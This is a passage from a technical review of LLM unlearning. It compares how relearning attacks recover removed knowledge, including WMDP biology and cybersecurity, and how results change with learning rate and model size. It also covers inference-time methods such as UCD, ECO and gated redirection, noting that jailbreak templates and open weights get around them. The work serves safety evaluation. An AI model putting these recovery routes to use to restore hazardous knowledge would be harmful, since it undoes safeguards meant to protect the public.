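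Xiao and colleagues also derived a formula for which changes come back. In a linear approximation of the network, the share of the change along a direction $k$ that relearning reverses is

$$\text{recovered share}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5% along the second. An attacker with a limited budget gets back the dominant directions and little else.

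The two studies are not fully independent, because Xiao and colleagues built on an earlier method by Sondej and Yang and both studies use the same filtered version of WMDP. But Xiao and colleagues also found that their method reduced the rise after relearning on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so the diagnosis is not specific to Llama. All of these models have 8 to 9 billion parameters.

### The learning rate can decide whether knowledge returns

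A robustness score from one model may reflect the learning rate more than the model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) showed this on Yi-6B in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied 100 removal requests in a row to make the model forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, then briefly fine-tuned it on all the data it was meant to forget. The table gives accuracy on the forget set, which was 78.9% before unlearning.

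| Learning rate | GA: unlearned → relearned | NPO: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 78.3 → 81.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 51.0 → 82.7 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 37.8 → 57.0 |

At the two lower rates, gradient ascent seemed to have ruined the model, but relearning fully restored it. At the highest rate, six times the middle one, the damage was permanent, and accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 1.8%. This is not successful unlearning, but a test that measured only the forget set would rank it as the most robust result in the table.

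This makes it risky to compare recovery across model sizes using one copied learning rate. If a larger model collapses at a rate that is safe for a 7B model, its knowledge may fail to return, and it will look more robust. If the copied rate is too low, the knowledge will return easily, and the larger model will look weaker. Comparisons need to report accuracy on retain text after relearning alongside the forget score.

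Xu and colleagues' attack also makes recovery easier than Sondej and colleagues' does, because it trains on the same text whose recall it then measures. Some of the rise must be new learning, which would explain why several models ended above their original accuracy. However, Xu and colleagues found that relearning on retain text or unrelated text also brought knowledge back, though more slowly, and that a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

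GradDiff combined with WAGLE, which updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set, resisted recovery better when the attacker had no forget text. After 50 unlearning requests, forget accuracy on Yi-6B had fallen from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. However, unlearning had also lowered retain accuracy by 14 points.

To get a warning before any attack, Xu and colleagues measured how far unlearning shifted each layer's average activations. After gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the average distance was about 10 at the lowest learning rate, 12 at the middle one and 133 at the highest. Relearning failed to repair the model only at the highest rate. Any cut-off based on this distance would need recalibrating for another model, because a model whose activations have larger norms can show a larger distance for the same proportional change.

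Xu and colleagues repeated the runs with 100 requests on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B, and describe the behaviour as qualitatively consistent with the main results. This supports the conclusion that, from 3B to 14B, accuracy straight after unlearning is not enough to tell whether the knowledge will come back.

### Reasons to expect easier recovery in larger models

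Larger models learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning. In Borisiuk and colleagues' UNLamb experiments, the 8B Llama learned nearly all of the retain facts in five epochs, while the 1B model learned 13% of them. An attacker who fine-tunes for a fixed number of epochs may therefore recover more unlearned knowledge from a larger model. These results are good evidence about learning new facts but indirect evidence about recovering old ones, particularly when the attacker trains on different facts from those in the test.

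Larger models may also have more ways to retrieve a fact. Krishnan and colleagues found that after their models had stopped answering direct questions, the larger ones could still complete more biographies. Shah and colleagues' results on senators fit this explanation, with recall under authority prompts after GA+KL rising from 10% at 2.7B to 36% at 13B. Both studies, though, used settings that may not have suited each size equally well.

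The weight updates also provide weak evidence of an effect of model size. The attacker's fine-tuning put 27% of its analysed update into the top 50 directions at a layer about a third of the way up Llama-3.2-3B, and 34% at a similar relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B. If attackers concentrate more on the dominant directions as models grow, unlearning methods that change the same directions will become easier to reverse. However, two models can't establish that trend, and the share of the unlearning methods' own updates in the top directions hardly differed between them.

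### Reasons to expect harder recovery

A larger model may tolerate more unlearning, and more unlearning can be harder to reverse. Sondej and colleagues ran RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B with different limits on how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could move. Raising the limit a hundredfold, from the smallest to the largest, lowered the biology probability after relearning from 7.7% to 0.5%. With the largest limit, MMLU fell from 71% to 49%. If the same change did less damage to a 70B model, its developers could allow a larger one. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that utility after unlearning rises with model size, which is consistent with this, but they did not report the models' utility before unlearning.

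Greater width may also help unlearning resist recovery. RepSelect became more robust as it avoided more of the dominant directions, up to about 128, and its robustness changed little between 128 and 1,024. Activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, so the directions worth avoiding take up a small part of the space. In Llama 3.1 70B they have 8,192. If the number of these shared directions grows more slowly than the width, a wider model has more dimensions in which to make changes that relearning does not easily undo. This would benefit only methods that target those dimensions, which GradDiff, NPO and RMU do not.

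Shah and colleagues' Harry Potter result is the most direct evidence that recovery gets harder as models grow, but it is weak for the reasons above. Unlearning with GA+KL did remove more Harry Potter recall from the larger models, 41 or 42 points for the 8B and 13B models against 34 for OPT-2.7B, but those models also had more recall to begin with.

Attackers also need more hardware for a larger model. Sondej and colleagues ran the 8B model on a GPU with 96 GB of memory, and the rival methods on DeepSeek-V2-Lite needed one with 180 GB. The cost may deter casual attackers, but it is a poor safeguard. Sondej and colleagues note that earlier researchers used LoRA fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. Refusal training may be easier to reverse than good unlearning, but the experiment shows that outsiders can fine-tune a 70B model.

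### Relearning tests beyond 13B

The largest dense model in these relearning studies is Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues changed the weights of Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B but did not fine-tune either model afterwards. Sondej and colleagues list a learning-rate range for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30B total and 3B active parameters, but don't include it among the three models in their main comparison. Their results at 8B and 9B don't show what would happen in a dense 70B model, which would have about eight times as many weights for both the developer and the attacker to change.

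Testing one unlearned 70B model would take little compute. Sondej and colleagues' 3,600 relearning attacks used 325 GPU-hours, or about five and a half minutes each. If time scales linearly with parameter count, an attack on a 70B model would take less than one GPU-hour, split across several GPUs to fit the model in memory. Finding good unlearning settings first would take longer. The median search of 30 trials took 4.7 hours in their study, and the same scaling gives about 40 hours per method at 70B. A developer that has already unlearned a model of this size has done that search and would need little extra compute for the relearning test.

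## Unlearning on a 70B model without changing its weights

Few researchers have tested relearning on models above 14B, partly because few have done unlearning on models that large. One way to unlearn in a large model is to leave its weights alone and correct its output as it runs. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) did this with Llama-2-70B. The name stands for Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding, after contrastive decoding, an earlier technique that improves a model's text by comparing the predictions of two models.

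### How two small models correct a large one

UCD starts from a small model that has never seen the forget data. The user fine-tunes one copy of it on the forget set and another on the retain set. To choose each new token, the large model and both small ones read the same text, and the code combines their predictions:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y|x) = \log P(y|x) - \alpha\,\big[\log A_{\text{forget}}(y|x) - \log A_{\text{retain}}(y|x)\big]$$

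Here $P$ is the large model, $A_{\text{forget}}$ and $A_{\text{retain}}$ are the small ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the two small models give a token the same score, the large model's score for it doesn't change. If the forget-set model scores the token much higher than the retain-set model does, the large model's score falls. The code then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

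Suppose a question has three possible next tokens, and the first begins the answer that the model should forget. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Forgotten answer | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Small model, forget set | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Small model, retain set | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Corrected, α = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
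| Corrected, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Corrected, α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

With α = 1, the formula multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities. The forgotten answer gets 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.11, and the alternatives get 0.28 and 0.18. Dividing these three values by their sum gives the last row.

The strength of the correction depends on how strongly the small models memorised the text. If the large model had given the memorised answer a probability of 0.99, with the other 0.01 split in the same proportions, α = 1 would leave the forgotten answer at 0.73, and lowering it to 0.31 would take an α of 1.5. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that if the small models' difference is always m times the difference between the large model and its retrained version, setting α to 1/m recovers the retrained model exactly. Larger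 models memorise more strongly, so m is probably below 1 when the small models are much smaller, and the best α is then above 1.

They tried α values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. On Llama-2-13B, 0.5 was best for TOFU's Forget05, while 1, the largest value they tried, was best for Forget10 and MUSE News. The choice of α had a large effect on MUSE News, where verbatim recall was 53 at α = 0.1 and 20.5 at α = 1, compared with 21 for the retrained model.

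### Results at 13B and 70B

For Llama-2-13B, the small models were Llama-2-7B. The table gives results on Forget10, averaged over three seeds. Recall is again the overlap with the true answer.

| Method | Recall, forgotten authors | Recall, retained authors | Probability of the answer, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GA | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
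| NPO | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| UCD | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| UCD, lowering scores only | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

UCD came close to the reference on the forgotten authors and showed more knowledge of the retained ones. On Forget05, it also passed TOFU's test of similarity to the retrained model. GA and GradDiff collapsed, and both answered one question by repeating the word "story". Suriyakumar and colleagues ran these two methods with the benchmarks' public code, which was developed around smaller models, so the collapse at 13B may again be due to settings copied from smaller models.

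The reference row is puzzling because it appears to describe the retrained model, which should have learned the retained authors, yet it recalls them no better than authors it was not trained on. The variant in the last row can only lower token scores, and it still recalled 78% of the retained answers. This suggests that the original model recalled those authors much better than the reference did. UCD may have higher utility than the reference simply because it preserves some of the original model's knowledge of them.

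The 70B result has the same problem. On Forget10, UCD with Llama-2-13B as the small models came close to the retrained 70B model on forgetting, and its utility was about 62%, against 45% for the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the gain to contrastive decoding, which often improves text quality. But Di Gennaro and colleagues' retrained Llama-2-7B had a utility of 61% on the same task, so 45% is low for a 70B model that has learned its training data. The experiment shows that small models can steer a 70B model away from the forget set, but not that UCD beats retraining. Nor does it show that UCD beats NPO at 70B, because there is no NPO result at that size.

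UCD also needs a small model with no knowledge of the forget data. Such a model is easy to get when the forget data is about invented authors or consists of news articles published after Llama 2's training cutoff. Suriyakumar and colleagues skipped the Harry Potter half of MUSE because they couldn't get such a model without pretraining one. Removing WMDP's biology knowledge would raise the same difficulty. The small models must also use the same tokenizer as the large one, so in practice they often come from the same model family.

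### What fine-tuning a 70B model takes

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the rival methods only up to 13B because their largest machine was a single node of eight H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory. At 70B, GradDiff and NPO ran out of memory.

A rough estimate of how close they were assumes that the user trains every weight with AdamW, stores weights and gradients in 16 bits, and stores the optimiser's two running averages in 32 bits. It leaves out the activations that training keeps for computing gradients.

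| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Optimiser averages | 8 | 56 GB | 560 GB |
| Frozen reference copy | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Total | 14 | 98 GB | 980 GB |

A 7B model fits on one H200, but a 70B model needs 980 GB of the node's 1,128 GB. That leaves about 18 GB per GPU for activations, which may well be too little.

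GA needs no reference copy, so it takes 840 GB. *UCD* lists GA as training on the eight H200s, although its introduction calls every existing method infeasible at 70B. GradDiff holds the same weights as GA and adds a second batch of text, but computing the two gradients one after the other would take hardly more memory than GA. NPO doesn't need the reference copy during training either, because its loss uses only one number per forget text from the original model, and the code can compute those numbers beforehand. Lighter forms of training such as LoRA would save far more memory. The failures at 70B therefore seem to come from the code that Suriyakumar and colleagues ran at least as much as from the methods.

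RMU should be even easier, because the three layers it updated in Dang and colleagues' runs would hold only about 2.6 billion parameters in Llama-2-70B. The gradients and optimiser averages for those parameters take 26 GB. With two full copies of the model, the total is about 306 GB, which fits on three H200s. A run at layer 18 might fit on one GPU, because it could skip loading the 62 layers above, which RMU's losses don't use.

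The need to search for RMU's settings is therefore a more likely reason than memory that researchers so rarely test it at 70B. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) used a steering coefficient of 45 for Llama-3.1-8B and 460 for Qwen2.5-14B, with retain weights of 1,300 and 350, so the values for one model would have been little help with the other. The same study ran both RMU and NPO on Yi-34B, which shows that changing the weights is practical well above 13B.

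UCD moves computation from training to inference. Suriyakumar and colleagues list two 48 GB L40 GPUs for training the small models and four H200s for running the 70B system, compared with one H200 for the 70B model alone. Adding two 13B models to the 70B model increases the number of parameters that process each token by about 37%, while adding two 7B models to a 13B model roughly doubles it. The relative overhead shrinks as the main model grows, if the small models stay the same size, but it applies to every reply, including those unrelated to the forget set.

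### Corrupting the prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, avoid that overhead by first checking whether a prompt concerns the forget set. Their method, ECO, works as follows:

1. A small classifier reads the prompt and estimates whether it falls within the topic to forget.
2. If it doesn't, the large model answers normally.
3. If it does, the code adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer.
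4. The unchanged model answers the damaged prompt.

The main setting on the model's side is the noise strength, $\sigma$. To tune it, the code tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower value and moves towards whichever gives scores closer to a target:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \sigma - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu) - d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the target, $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ is the step size. This only requires running the model, not computing gradients through it. For WMDP, Liu and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions, then used the same value on every other model.

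ECO was tested on 100 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. The table gives WMDP accuracy before and after ECO for seven of them. DeepSeek-V2, the largest, is a mixture-of-experts model with 236B total and 21B active parameters.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 43.1 → 26.7 | 31.5 → 24.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2 → 24.7 | 43.1 → 24.4 |
| Yi-34B | 74.0 → 25.9 | 49.7 → 25.3 |
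| Llama-2-70B | 66.7 → 26.3 | 41.3 → 25.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.0 → 23.6 | 53.9 → 26.0 |
| Falcon-180B | 71.4 → 23.1 | 44.4 → 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 76.5 → 23.2 | 48.9 → 23.8 |

General ability didn't change in any of the seven models, because the classifier almost never flagged an unrelated question. This appears to be the widest transfer of settings in the unlearning literature, with the same value carrying over from 7B to 236B.

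The result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that can't read the question will score at chance, about 25%, whatever its size. Three of the models, Qwen1.5-1.8B, Qwen1.5-4B and the 70B StableBeluga2, ended with identical scores on all three WMDP subjects (24.1, 26.5 and 24.6). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to match to the decimal unless they gave the same letter to nearly every question. Liu and colleagues found this behaviour on economics questions, where several models scored exactly 35.8% because they kept answering D.

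Imitating a retrained model is harder, and the evidence on it conflicts. On TOFU, Liu and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on Llama-2-7B for Forget01 and reused it for Phi-1.5 and the larger forget sets, with close to perfect forget quality. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* retested ECO on Llama 3 models and found little forgetting, with even less in larger models (scores are in the table in the next part). The retest used newer models and a different measure, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it gives reason to doubt that one noise strength suits every model when the target is more demanding than chance-level performance.

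ECO also depends on its classifier. Other researchers found that Liu and colleagues' first WMDP classifiers relied on the line naming the exam subject instead of the question. Liu and colleagues then trained a new one on 3,000 synthetic questions without that line. In a harder test, with only two chemistry questions among the training examples, the classifier missed about 27% of the questions it should have caught. Such mistakes don't depend on the size of the main model, so a provider can test and retrain the classifier without changing the 70B model.

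### Rotating the activations

Gated activation redirection also checks each prompt first, but it acts inside the network. Before deployment, the code groups the forget texts by topic and records the model's average activation for each group at one layer. When a prompt resembles one of the groups, the code takes that group's average, removes the part it shares with ordinary retain text, and scales what is left to the typical activation norm. This gives a vector $\hat v$. The code subtracts some of it from each activation $h$ and restores the original length:

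$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v\rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ in this formula is a fraction of the activation norm, so it means roughly the same thing in every model. Adaptive RMU uses the norm for the same reason.

The layer is chosen by relative depth, and a similar rule seems to suit RMU. After a sweep on Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers placed the edit a quarter of the way up the network. They kept that fraction for the other Llama models and for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, where it gave layers 9 of 35, 11 of 42 and 6 of 24. They describe the choice as a "one-time calibration". Checking a new model takes one evaluation for each candidate layer and strength, with no training. In an 80-layer model, the rule would give layer 20.

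The table gives memorisation scores on TOFU. A higher score means less memorisation of the forget set, and the aim is to match the retrained model's score.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 4 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 8 of 32 |
| Strength | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Forget01: before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Forget01: retrained | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
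| Forget01: gated redirection | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Forget01: ECO | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Forget05: retrained | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Forget05: gated redirection | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Forget05: ECO | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Utility stayed within 0.01 of its starting value in all six gated-redirection runs, so the depth rule transferred across these sizes without obvious trouble. Forgetting weakened as the models grew, however, even though the 8B model used a higher strength. A separate settings search raised the 8B model's combined score for forgetting and utility on Forget01 from 0.58 to 0.64. Results also varied by model family. Both Gemma models came within 0.03 of the retrained scores, while the Qwen models fell 0.13 to 0.17 short.

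None of these models has more than 8B parameters. The method should be practical at 70B, since preparing it took at most 11 minutes on one GPU for the Llama models. Whether the drop from 1B to 8B would continue is unknown.

Its gate can miss prompts too. It fired on 86% of direct questions about the forget set, and on 74% of the same questions wrapped in jailbreak templates. Any prompt the gate misses goes to the original model, with all its knowledge intact.

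### What happens when the weights are public

All three methods leave the forgotten knowledge in the weights, which is acceptable for a company that hosts the model and controls every request. Liu and colleagues assume that users can see the model's text and token scores but never its weights, and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* limits its method to closed-weight serving.

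Anyone who downloads the weights can recover the original model by leaving out the classifier, the stored vectors or the small models. This takes no training data and no GPU time beyond running the model, whereas relearning requires fine-tuning. The extra parts can also leak the forget set. In UCD, one of the small models is trained only on the forget set after its base training. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting their method as permanent deletion, which matters for anyone hoping to use it to satisfy a privacy request.

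For open models, then, the developer has to change the weights before release, and the tested sizes are much smaller there.

| Method | Changes the weights | Largest model tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | yes | Yi-34B |
| RMU | yes | Yi-34B; Mixtral-8x7B (47B total, 13B active) |
| Gated activation redirection | no | Llama-3.1-8B |
| UCD | no | Llama-2-70B |
| ECO | no | DeepSeek-V2 (236B total, 21B active) |

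Kimi K2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It has four times as many parameters as the largest model in the ECO tests and about 21 times as many as Mixtral. On the assumptions above, full fine-tuning with a frozen reference copy would take 14 TB of memory, or about 100 H200s before counting activations. A developer that can pretrain such a model has that many GPUs, and RMU would need only a fraction of them. Most outside researchers don't have that many, so they are unlikely to be the first to find out whether a steering coefficient or learning rate from a 7B model is useful at that size.
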